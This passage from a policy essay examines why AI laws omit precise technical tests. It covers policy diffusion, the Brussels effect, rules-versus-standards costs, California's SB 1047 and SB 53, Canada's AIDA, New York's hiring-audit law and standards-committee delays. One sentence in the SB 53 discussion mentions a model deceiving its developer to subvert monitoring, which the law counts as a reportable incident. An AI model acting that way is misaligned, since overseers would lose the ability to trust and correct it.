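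These findings are mostly correlations, but DellaVigna and Kim also looked at states that switched from divided to single-party control. Since 2000, such a switch has made a state more likely to pass laws typical of the ruling party but has not affected its chance of passing bipartisan ones.

A policy's merits may have little influence on whether governments adopt it, as Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows. The Affordable Care Act offered to help states expand Medicaid, with the federal government paying the full cost for new enrollees until 2016 and 90% afterwards. Republican states tended to hold back, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. A state's politics had not predicted when it joined the original programme, which began in 1966 with a less generous subsidy.

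Laws have also spread faster among US states since 2000, with more of them reaching 11 to 20 states within ten years, but the share reaching more than 20 hasn't changed. A simple, cheap policy can therefore spread only among states governed by the same party. Data on US states cannot show whether countries divide into blocs in the same way.

### Problems with a ready-made solution

The availability of a technical solution seems to matter a great deal to whether a policy spreads between countries. Kern and colleagues compared five environmental innovations and found that soil protection laws spread much more slowly than the others. New Zealand passed one in 1967, but hardly any other country followed until the late 1990s, long after almost all industrialised countries had passed laws on air and water.

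The study attributes the slow spread of soil protection policy mainly to the structure of the problem. Soil damage is hard to see, its causes include farming and construction, few people suffer acutely from it, and authority over it is scattered among ministries. There was also no standard technical fix to soften the conflict between polluters and everyone else, no early law that served as a template, and no international organisation that took up the cause. With at least half a dozen explanations for one case, the study cannot isolate the effect of the missing technology. AI robustness also lacks an agreed technical solution, but it is highly visible and international organisations are eager to promote it.

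Carbon and energy taxes help test whether vague policies spread more easily, because a tax names a quantity and a rate, which is about as specific as law gets. Economists had recommended such taxes since the 1970s, yet the first comprehensive ones date from 1990, and by the end of that decade only European countries had them. Kern and colleagues attribute this to powerful, well-organised industries that would have lost money. The obstacle was cost rather than precision, although a tax rate makes the cost very easy to see.

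The idea of national ecolabels, which mark less harmful products, spread well ahead of any agreement on criteria. Germany introduced the first in 1978 and had the only one for ten years. Canada followed in 1988, the Nordic countries in 1989, and by 1992 almost all OECD countries had a label or were about to. Labels were easy to adopt because they are voluntary. But governments put different bodies in charge and chose different criteria, and by the time the EU introduced its own label in 1992, countries that already had one were unwilling to give it up. Detailed criteria did spread to Austria, which took over some of Germany's lists directly. Germany had already written them, and the two neighbours share a language.

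If AI law follows the same sequence and a general duty spreads first, each government may write its own tests for meeting it, and any shared tests that come later will have to replace them.

The figures on environmental bodies come from Busch and Jörgens's project on 22 environmental policy innovations in 43 countries, summarised in *International patterns of environmental policy change and convergence*. All eighteen eastern countries had an environment ministry by 2003, but only eight had an environment agency, which collects data and does research. Among the 25 industrialised countries, 24 had a ministry and 18 had an agency. The visible part of environmental government seems to have spread further than the technical part, but the comparison is imperfect because governments in the 1970s often treated ministries and agencies as alternatives, and some agencies did a ministry's job. *The Global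 Diffusion of Regulatory Instruments* (Busch, Jörgens and Tews, 2005) concludes that an instrument's characteristics determined how far and how fast it spread, but that concern for legitimacy and pressure to conform also influenced governments.

### Complexity is not the same as precision

None of this research addresses the question about AI law. Researchers have coded whether policies are complex, costly, popular or contested, but not whether a law contains a test that someone could fail.

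A policy can be precise without being complicated. A blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% is precise and simple, whereas a duty to maintain a risk-management system throughout a product's life is vague and complicated. The limit should spread faster than the duty if complexity slows adoption, but more slowly if precision does.

The main US database records whether a state adopted a policy and in which year. As DellaVigna and Kim point out, it has neither the text of the laws nor settings such as the level of a minimum wage. Two states that adopted data-security laws in the same year would look identical in it, even if one law required "reasonable" protection and the other specified the encryption.

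Precision may slow a policy's spread, because industries can see from a number what they will pay, and officials need expertise to judge whether the number is right. But precision could also help a policy spread. Kern and colleagues note that governments in a hurry tend to copy tried and tested solutions, because designing their own takes time and carries risk, and a finished specification saves more work than a principle does. Testing these ideas would mean reading statutes and recording which ones name a measured quantity, a procedure and a pass mark. *Policy Design Complexity and Policy Outputs* (Charles, Siddiki and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to measure complexity from a policy's text, though it studies how policies work in practice, not how they spread. A similar measure of precision would be a good start.

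### Can EU rules on AI spread through markets?

A rule can spread to other countries through companies as well as governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes its two forms. In the *de jure* form, other governments use EU law as a template. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because making one product for all markets is cheaper than making two. This requires a market too valuable to leave and a product that is hard to divide between markets. The standard example of the Brussels effect is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which companies such as Apple and Google applied worldwide and which influenced laws in Brazil and California.

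The *de facto* effect can spread technical content better than any of the legislative routes. A company that redesigns its product to pass a European test sells the same version in countries that don't require the test.

Opinions differ on whether this will happen with the AI Act. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued that the Act would probably influence other countries through both forms. That year Alex Engler expected its influence to be patchier, partly because many smartphone apps already have separate national versions. Crum is more doubtful still, arguing that customers can swap AI applications like plug-ins, without the network effects that tie people to a social media platform, so providers can sell different versions in different places. This is especially easy when the AI is built into a car or a medical device.

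How easily another government can copy a rule depends largely on what the rule requires of companies. If it requires a technical file, an entry in an EU database and a representative in Europe, a provider can do all three for Europe and nothing for Canada, while offering the same model in both. If it requires the model itself to withstand a given set of attacks, the provider has to train and test a hardened model. Keeping the weaker one for everybody else would mean maintaining, testing and updating two models, so shipping the hardened one everywhere will often be cheaper.

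That argument has exceptions in both directions. If hardening makes the model slower or less useful, the company has a reason to keep the old version for customers outside Europe. Filters around a model are also easy to switch on in one country and off in another. But some paperwork is hard to split by country, since a company with one engineering team may find it simpler to run one risk-management process than two.

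Crum's argument is also weaker for general-purpose models than for the applications built on them, because few companies can afford to build such models and training a second version is expensive. But even for these models, a test has to exist before a company can build to it. Most of the Act's requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues sorted concern processes or documents. Those on accuracy and robustness could change the product itself, which makes them the best suited to spreading through markets, but legislators left them without pass marks.

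Crum thinks other governments may well copy the Act's outright bans, which are among its few concrete rules. He also counts the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI as relatively concrete. Most of the Act sets procedures that rely on European bodies to supply their substance, and he considers that a poor template. General language can still spread most easily, because any parliament can copy a phrase like "an appropriate level of robustness". But it can't copy the European standards committees that are supposed to work out what the phrase means, so it has to find a definition elsewhere.

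His article is a forecast based on features of the market and the law. He wrote it while much of the Act's detail was still missing, and he says it was too early to measure the effect. The early signs he cites are modest. A statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns but did not call it a major inspiration. China and every EU member supported the statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

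Crum expects something closer to what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call "experimentalist governance", in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. That would be learning, the mechanism most likely to carry technical content from one government to another. But governments can only learn from results they can compare, and they don't yet have comparable results for robustness.

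## Why do legislators leave out the technical content, and who supplies it then?

The EU could have set a metric and a minimum score in Article 15 of the AI Act, but it left both to a standards committee.

Legislators may leave out technical detail because it takes expertise to write and can be out of date within a couple of years. Vague wording can also hold together a majority that would split over a specific number, and it protects politicians from blame for choosing a bad one. Since all of these motives lead to vague statutes, the text of a statute rarely shows which one mattered. Cases where lawmakers had both a more specific and a vaguer version to consider, as in California, are more informative.

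### What a precise rule costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise rules with those of open-ended rules, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which Kaplow calls "standards". A precise rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to settle its content in advance. An open-ended rule usually costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it and the court that judges them afterwards have to work out what it requires.

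Suppose a precise rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time a company or a court has to apply it, while an open-ended rule costs 10 to write and 5 each time (the figures are invented). After 22 cases the open-ended rule is still slightly cheaper, at 120 in total against 122, but from the 23rd case onwards the precise rule is cheaper.

A precise blood-alcohol limit is worth the research needed to set it because drivers decide millions of times a year whether they are fit to drive. Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. If five companies each release three a year, a rule covers only 15 cases a year. Suppose a precise rule costs 100 units to write and 1 per case to apply, while an open-ended rule costs 10 to write and 5 per case. Over three years, the precise rule costs 145 and the open-ended one 235. But if the precise rule becomes outdated after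 one year, it has cost 115, compared with 85 for the open-ended one. Fast-moving technology therefore makes precise rules less worthwhile, even when they are no harder to write.

High stakes complicate this calculation. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires. Suppose an open-ended duty makes a company one percentage point more likely, with each release, to misread the law and release a model that does 1,000 worth of damage. That adds an expected cost of 10 to each case, raising the cost of the open-ended rule from 5 to 15, so the precise rule becomes cheaper by the seventh case. A real catastrophe would cost far more relative to drafting, which seems to favour precision even with a handful of companies.

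That holds only if the drafters know the right content. A precise rule could require a test that misses the dangerous behaviour, and companies might stop looking once they had passed it. If this made the same accident two percentage points more likely, the precise rule would cost 21 per case, compared with 15 for the vague rule, and no number of cases would justify it. High stakes increase the harm from both a vague rule and a precise but wrong one.

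The legislature pays for drafting, while companies, inspectors and courts pay for each case. Over 100 cases, the open-ended rule costs 510 in total and the precise one 200, but the legislature pays 10 for the open-ended rule and 100 for the precise one. A parliament short of time and staff therefore has a reason to choose the rule that costs society more. Companies may not object, since they know their own compliance costs better than any regulator does, and under an open-ended duty they can argue that more safety would have been unreasonable.

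If a government can copy another's good specification for only 20, the precise rule is cheaper from the third case onward. Austria did something like this when it adopted German ecolabel criteria. The first good specification is therefore worth much more to the world than to the government that pays for it, so each government has some reason to wait for another to go first.

### Can legislators buy the expertise?

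US states often set up study committees because they lack the technical staff to write AI policy, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted 31 states that had created such a committee and 18 that had published at least one report. They read reports from all 18 and compared the risks in them with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from the academic literature. The reports discussed benefits more than risks. Their coverage of risks was mostly brief and unspecific, and it only partly matched the catalogue.

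The researchers work in or near human-computer interaction and partly judged the committees by that field's concerns. Committee reports are also advice and aren't expected to read like draft laws. But if the committees meant to supply expertise produce little that a drafter could turn into a test, the statute probably won't contain one.

For general-purpose models, hiring experts may not be enough. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these models with systems built for one task, such as sorting job applications. An evaluator can compare a single-task system's output with known right answers, test it only on the kind of input it will receive, and expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with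 multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people give the model. Regulators then fall back on properties they can measure, such as the computation used in training, though these are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They recommend regulating uses and their effects instead. That would suit hiring software, where the harm comes from a particular decision. It works less well for a risk like a model evading its developer's control, which isn't tied to any one use.

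Measurement problems better explain why laws lack pass marks for controllability than why they lack deadlines for incident reports, since deadlines are simple to write. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is and when its content is decided as separate questions.

### Words that everybody can vote for

Vague wording can win a majority when no specific number would. Imagine a parliament of 100 members. Forty insist that CV-sorting software find at least 90% of suitable candidates, 35 will accept no figure above 60%, and the other 25 oppose any law. Neither number can pass, but a duty to find an "appropriate" share gets 75 votes, because both camps expect the regulator or the courts to interpret the word their way. One camp will be disappointed, but by then the argument has moved to a committee or a courtroom, where far fewer people are watching.

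If this explains much, bills should gain support as they become less demanding. California offers a rough test, because Senator Scott Wiener took two bills on frontier models through the legislature a year apart. SB 1047 would have made developers take specific precautions, while SB 53 mainly makes them disclose the precautions they take. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that SB 1047 passed the Senate by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53. The milder bill won 78% of the Senate votes cast, barely more than the 77% for SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

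The test is rough partly because SB 1047 had been softened before the final vote. An early version, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let a developer declare a model safe only if the developer could "reasonably exclude" that it had a hazardous capability. The final text requires "reasonable care" to prevent harm, which is easier to show than the absence of a capability. Late amendments also removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. These concessions may have won votes that a harsher bill would have lost.

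Some changes made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved them up to 2026. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, so the bill's supporters had less need for ambiguity than lawmakers in the EU, where a majority of the Parliament and most national governments must accept the same text.

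### What California dropped and what it kept

Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) but signed SB 53, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 1047 concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

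| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down promptly, in place before training starts | No such duty |
| Release | Ban on release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish how they review risk before release |
| Safety plan | Requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check | A published framework, with danger thresholds the developer sets itself |
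| Testing | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Computing providers | Identity checks on customers who buy enough computation to train a covered model | No such duty |
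| Public bodies | A new Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance | The existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection against retaliation | Protection against retaliation |
| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was more specific than SB 53, but it would have let developers choose their own tests. It didn't quantify "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", and it didn't define "promptly" in the shutdown duty. A state agency would have issued more specific guidance each year from 2027. The shutdown duty came closest to a technical requirement, since an inspector could have asked for a demonstration.

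The bill's other strength was that it would have let outsiders check a developer's work by repeating its tests, auditing the developer every year and comparing its conduct with commitments written in objective terms. SB 53 dropped all of these checks but kept the duties to publish, to report incidents and to let employees speak up.

SB 53 also added duties of its own. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

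According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature therefore made this practice compulsory without having to decide what a good framework contains. The main change is that a large developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

This gives companies a reason to write loosely, because they can break only the commitments they make. A company that promises to stop deployment at a stated score on a stated test takes on more legal risk than one that promises careful review. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring objective commitments and letting courts consider whether a developer's plan was worse than its rivals'. Under SB 53, the main check on vagueness is publicity, since anyone can compare two frameworks and criticise the vaguer one.

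Some of the changes from SB 1047 to SB 53 are hard to explain by the cost of expertise. Extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days saves the drafter no research. The change in which incidents count is a choice about how much companies must report. SB 1047 covered events that merely raised the risk of critical harm, while most of SB 53's categories require that harm has occurred.

The fear that technical details will become outdated doesn't explain their omission well either. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency revise its computation thresholds every year. Under SB 53, which he signed, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions that take effect only if the legislature adopts them, so its definitions are harder to update.

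In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Governor Newsom called adaptability "critical". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 has the same features, since it uses the same training-computation threshold, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used.

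The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe the stated reasons for the veto and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation more likely. Gluck (2024) reported on the legal site Lawfare that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly resisted. The bills differ most in their potential cost to developers. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued a developer for damages if its model caused harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also mentioned. SB 53 allows only the capped penalty.

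Industry opposition to those costs is the most likely explanation, though one governor's two decisions cannot prove it. An expert group on frontier AI had also reported to Newsom between the two bills, and SB 53 cites its recommendations. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If other states follow it, they will require developers to publish a framework, and developers will again supply the contents.

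### A bill that left out too much

A vague bill can also lose support. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in 2022 as part of a larger bill. AIDA described "high-impact" systems, harm and companies' obligations in general terms and let a ministry write the specifics later, without another debate in Parliament. Industry, unions, civil society groups and academics criticised it, and many said they couldn't judge a law whose rules hadn't been written yet. AIDA lapsed in 2025 without becoming law.

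*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a June 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that this criticism killed the bill. The immediate cause was the end of the parliamentary session in January 2025. But the government had had two and a half years to pass the bill, and the objections explain much of why it hadn't.

The failure of AIDA, Canada's AI bill, suggests that ambiguity produces agreement when each side expects to win the later argument over details. In the imagined parliament, both camps vote for "appropriate" for that reason. Canadian critics weren't confident that a ministry working alone would settle the details in their favor. The EU left out at least as much about robustness, but it listed the high-risk uses in the Act itself and left the details to standards bodies, under a procedure companies had known since 1985. Companies could also send their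 own engineers to those bodies. Just Security offers a different explanation, that the gap was more visible in the Canadian bill than in the European text. One failed bill isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Who takes the blame?

A legislator who votes for a numerical limit has to defend it. If the law allows a CV sorter to miss a quarter of suitable candidates, every rejected applicant can ask why Parliament accepted that. If the law only requires "appropriate" accuracy, the applicant complains to the company, the regulator or the committee that wrote the standard, and legislators can still take credit for regulating AI.

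This motive is the hardest to test, because politicians rarely admit to it. It predicts that when a vague law disappoints, critics will blame whoever had to fill in the details. The EU's delay fits that prediction, since accounts of it, including Just Security's, focus on the standards bodies that missed their deadline. But the bodies really were late, so the coverage would have been the same if legislators had delegated in good faith. Delegating did not protect the Canadian government, because critics attacked the delegation itself before anyone had used it.

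### Companies write the working definition

Companies have to comply with a law even when nobody has told them what compliance means. Just Security argues that a company's own documents then gradually come to define what the law requires in practice.

Suppose a government agency buys software to spot fraudulent benefit claims. The law requires accuracy and human oversight but sets no acceptable error rate. The vendor has to document that its system complies, so it decides what counts as accurate enough and writes, say, that up to 40% of flagged claims may turn out to be honest. If the software wrongly accuses people and they go to court, the vendor's file is the most detailed account of what the law might require, because there is no official specification. The argument in court then starts from 40%, and later cases may refer back to the court's answer.

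Just Security describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefit claims without an outside benchmark and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with parents of immigrant background. It argues that a published limit on errors would have forced a correction before the harm grew. That is plausible, but someone would have had to count the errors, and the most obvious candidate was the tax authority itself.

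The broader claim is partly a forecast, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties and courts have had little chance to rely on providers' documents under the AI Act. Courts also don't have to accept a company's view of its own duty. In *T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat owners lost although they had done what most of their industry did. Just Security accepts that providers' definitions may not survive review by a court or regulator. California is a clearer case, because SB 53 gives a developer's own framework legal force without a court ruling.

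Just Security attributes part of the gap to the different concerns of safety engineers and lawyers. Engineers ask how a system fails, what counts as an adequate test and how to measure risk before release, while lawyers ask who is responsible for a harm, what procedure a person is owed before a decision and how she can challenge it afterwards. Some requirements need both kinds of expertise, which few people have.

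The AI Act doesn't settle how much accuracy a provider should give up for human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, and Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, but the most accurate version of a medical system might be one whose reasoning no doctor can follow. An engineer can measure the loss of accuracy, and a lawyer can explain why a patient should have somebody to appeal to, but neither profession has an agreed way to weigh one against the other. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set out tests for dangerous capabilities in some detail but didn't say how the results would affect liability.

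Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together, because a text that one group writes and the other only reviews tends to keep the first group's vocabulary. It also wants research funders to pay for categories that both can use, which it expects to help the overstretched standards bodies. But it says neither step would close the gap on its own, and admits that joint drafting wouldn't fix the standards bodies' shortage of money or the incentive for companies on their working groups to keep requirements loose. Shared vocabulary wouldn't have saved SB 1047's audits either, since everyone understood what those meant.

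### A pass mark from 1978

American employment law shows that public bodies can fill such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, such as races or sexes. The statute doesn't specify how large a disparity matters or how an employer can justify one. In 1978 four federal agencies issued joint guidelines on employee selection that covered how to measure pass rates by group, how large a difference should cause concern and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

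Under the four-fifths rule, an employer divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one. A result below 0.8 suggests that the practice may be discriminatory. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.70 and the employer needs to explain the test. If 50 women pass, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold.

The ratio is a rule of thumb, and a low figure prompts investigation but doesn't prove discrimination. It can mislead when few people apply. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass the test, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. It may have helped the rule last that the agencies could publish a usable number without making it decide every case.

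The agencies wrote the guidelines fourteen years after Title VII passed, and designed them for pencil-and-paper tests. Neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools. According to Just Security, companies are working out the missing details themselves.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and, according to its guidance, began doing so on 5 July 2023.

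The law has two of the three parts of an operational criterion. It specifies a quantity to measure (the ratio of selection rates between groups by sex and by race or ethnicity) and a procedure (an independent audit), but no pass mark. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 therefore satisfies the law as long as the employer publishes the figure.

Lack of expertise can't explain the omission, because the city could easily have copied the 0.8 threshold from the federal guidelines. Copying it would have turned a rule of thumb into a binding limit, which may have deterred the drafters.

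For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published audit reports and 12 had published notices. Only eleven of the 391 employers had published both.

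The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, so these numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that definition if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without an audit report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which is true.

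The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The employers in the sample were mostly ones that recruit Cornell University graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

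Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Companies have a sound reason to do that, because the city required disclosure without protecting the employers who disclosed, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation.

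Enforcement didn't make up for this. The law gives the city agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, according to the study, so it depends on complaints from applicants, who often can't tell that an employer used a tool. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

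Critics blamed the agency, as the blame explanation predicts, although the city council had written a law that leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Local Law 144's coverage test is vaguer than its requirements, which take effect in practice only if an employer decides that it is covered. Most employers who replied to the researchers had decided that they were not. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can tell from its training computation and revenue whether the law applies, but it then writes its own thresholds, which the law requires it to follow.

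## Why do technical standards committees fall behind the laws that depend on them?

EU legislators wrote a robustness duty into law but left the test for it to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 has missed two deadlines and has so far produced one harmonised standard. The EU eventually postponed the duties too. Economists who study standards committees attribute delays like this partly to how the committees make decisions.

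### Consensus lets objectors buy time

Standards committees work by consensus, which the American National Standards Institute defines as substantial agreement among the directly and materially affected interests. This requires more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it.

There are good reasons to make standards committees deal with every objection. Most technical standards are voluntary, so a company that loses a vote can ignore the result. But the rule also helps a company that expects to lose. It can ask for more tests, find another problem in the draft or propose its own draft, and the others have to respond each time.

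Simcoe (2010) modelled this in *Standard Setting Committees*. Every committee member sponsors its own design, and the committee can adopt only one. In each round, the members pay to take part, and each may improve its design. The member with the best design then proposes it and can offer the others concessions, such as a cheap patent licence or a technical change that suits their products. If all accept, the design becomes the standard. If anyone refuses, nobody earns anything that round and another round begins.

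A standard is worth x to every member, and x rises with the quality of the design. The winner also gets a private benefit ω, for example because it collects licence fees or doesn't have to redesign its products. A concession that costs the winner b is worth only γb to the member that receives it, with γ between 0 and 1. A licence may cover a patent the other company barely needs, and many standards bodies discourage plain cash payments for fear of antitrust suits. Let V be what a member expects to get if the committee carries on, and β the discount for having to wait. In the simplest version of the model, a losing member accepts when

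x + γb ≥ βV

and the winner is willing to pay each of the k other members when

x + ω − kb ≥ βV

Suppose two companies have rival designs for a standard, and company A's is better. In this invented example, adopting A's design today is worth 10 to each company, plus 6 to A as the winner. If they settle in a year instead, the designs will have improved and the standard will be worth 11 to each. Each company will then have an even chance of winning the extra 6, but another year of meetings will cost each of them 2. Waiting is therefore worth 11 + 3 − 2 = 12 to each. Together they would get 26 by agreeing now and 24 by waiting, so they ought to agree now.

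Company B gets only 10 today, though, so it holds out unless A makes up the missing 2. If a concession keeps its full value, A gives up 2, keeps 14 and still does better than by waiting. If concessions lose 60% of their value when transferred, A has to give up 5 for B to receive 2. That leaves A with 11, so A would rather wait too, and both companies spend a year on a delay that makes them worse off on average. Without the winner's prize, both companies would agree now, because agreeing would be worth 10 to each and waiting only 9.

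Some delay is useful because designs improve in the meantime. If one company owned both designs, it would also wait as long as the improvement was worth more than the cost of waiting. Simcoe finds that a committee waits longer than this single owner only when both winners gain privately and concessions are costly.

### A test on internet standards

Simcoe tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. About half of the IETF's participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. As the internet became commercial, a committee's choice of protocol could help or hurt a company's existing products. For example, Microsoft and AOL brought instant messaging proposals to the same committee while they were competing for that market.

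For each committee, Simcoe measured the share of organisations on its email list that had commercial addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. If commercial topics were also technically harder, that difficulty could explain a link between this ratio and delay, so he needed a control. IETF standards specify what developers must do to be compatible. As a control, he used the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review, often in the same committee, but are not endorsed, so companies have little reason to block them. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of document, while a fight between companies over who benefits should delay only the standards.

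The drafts date from 1993 to 2003. Standards took an average of 774 days to go from first draft to final revision, compared with 595 days for the control documents. In the main regression, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's delay relative to the control documents. A 30-point rise, roughly the increase at the IETF, added about 234 days, or nearly eight months.

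That figure depends on the method used. Comparing documents only within the same committee lowers it to 5.4 days a point, or about five months in all. Another estimate raises it to 12.3 days, or about a year, by correcting for the chance that authors moved contested drafts onto the unendorsed track, as apparently happened to one draft that went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard. Looking at standards alone gives 4.2 days, or about four months. The main estimate is larger partly because the control documents came out slightly faster in the more commercial committees. Every estimate shows a delay, so it's reasonable to believe that commercial conflict slowed the IETF by several months.

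Conflict doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Over the period, the time to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year. The time to finish a control document, which nobody had much reason to fight over, also grew, by 31 days a year. This suggests that heavier workloads or more complicated technology caused more than half of the slowdown.

Two other findings fit the model. Relative to the control documents, standards proposed by academics and non-profit bodies took about five months longer than those proposed by companies. Simcoe thinks this is because they have less to trade, since a university can't offer a rival a deal in another committee. The effect shrinks and loses statistical significance when he compares documents within one committee. The link between commercial participation and delay was also strongest in committees working on applications, where the technology was changing fastest,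 and weakest where the basic protocols were already settled. AI is closer to the applications case.

### Who can break a deadlock?

Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* studies committees in which the sides can neither pay each other nor compromise. Each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up, which economists call a war of attrition. If only the sponsors know how good their designs are, and those with better designs hold out longer, the delay helps to select the better design. But the delay can last so long that picking a design at random at the start would have been better.

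Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral party with the power to end deadlocks can do better than either waiting for one side to give up or choosing at random straight away, even if it doesn't know which design is best. For example, a chair could let the sides argue for six months, by which time the sponsors of the weakest designs have probably given up, and then choose at random among the rest. Farrell and Simcoe also find that reducing what the winner stands to gain can shorten the delay and give members more reason to improve their proposals.

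JTC 21 has nobody in this role. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. They can comment on drafts but have no vote. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a finished standard, but that doesn't help the committee finish one.

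The Commission's fallback power to write common specifications comes closest to a neutral tie-break. Committee members would gain less by holding out if they knew the Commission would settle the question by a certain date. But they would have to believe it would meet that date, and its specifications were late too, according to the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties.

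### When delay itself pays

Simcoe's model assumes that every committee member ultimately wants a standard. Internet companies can't sell products that work together until they agree on a protocol, so the model assumes that members earn nothing during the delay. But some of the people writing a safety standard may prefer no rule at all.

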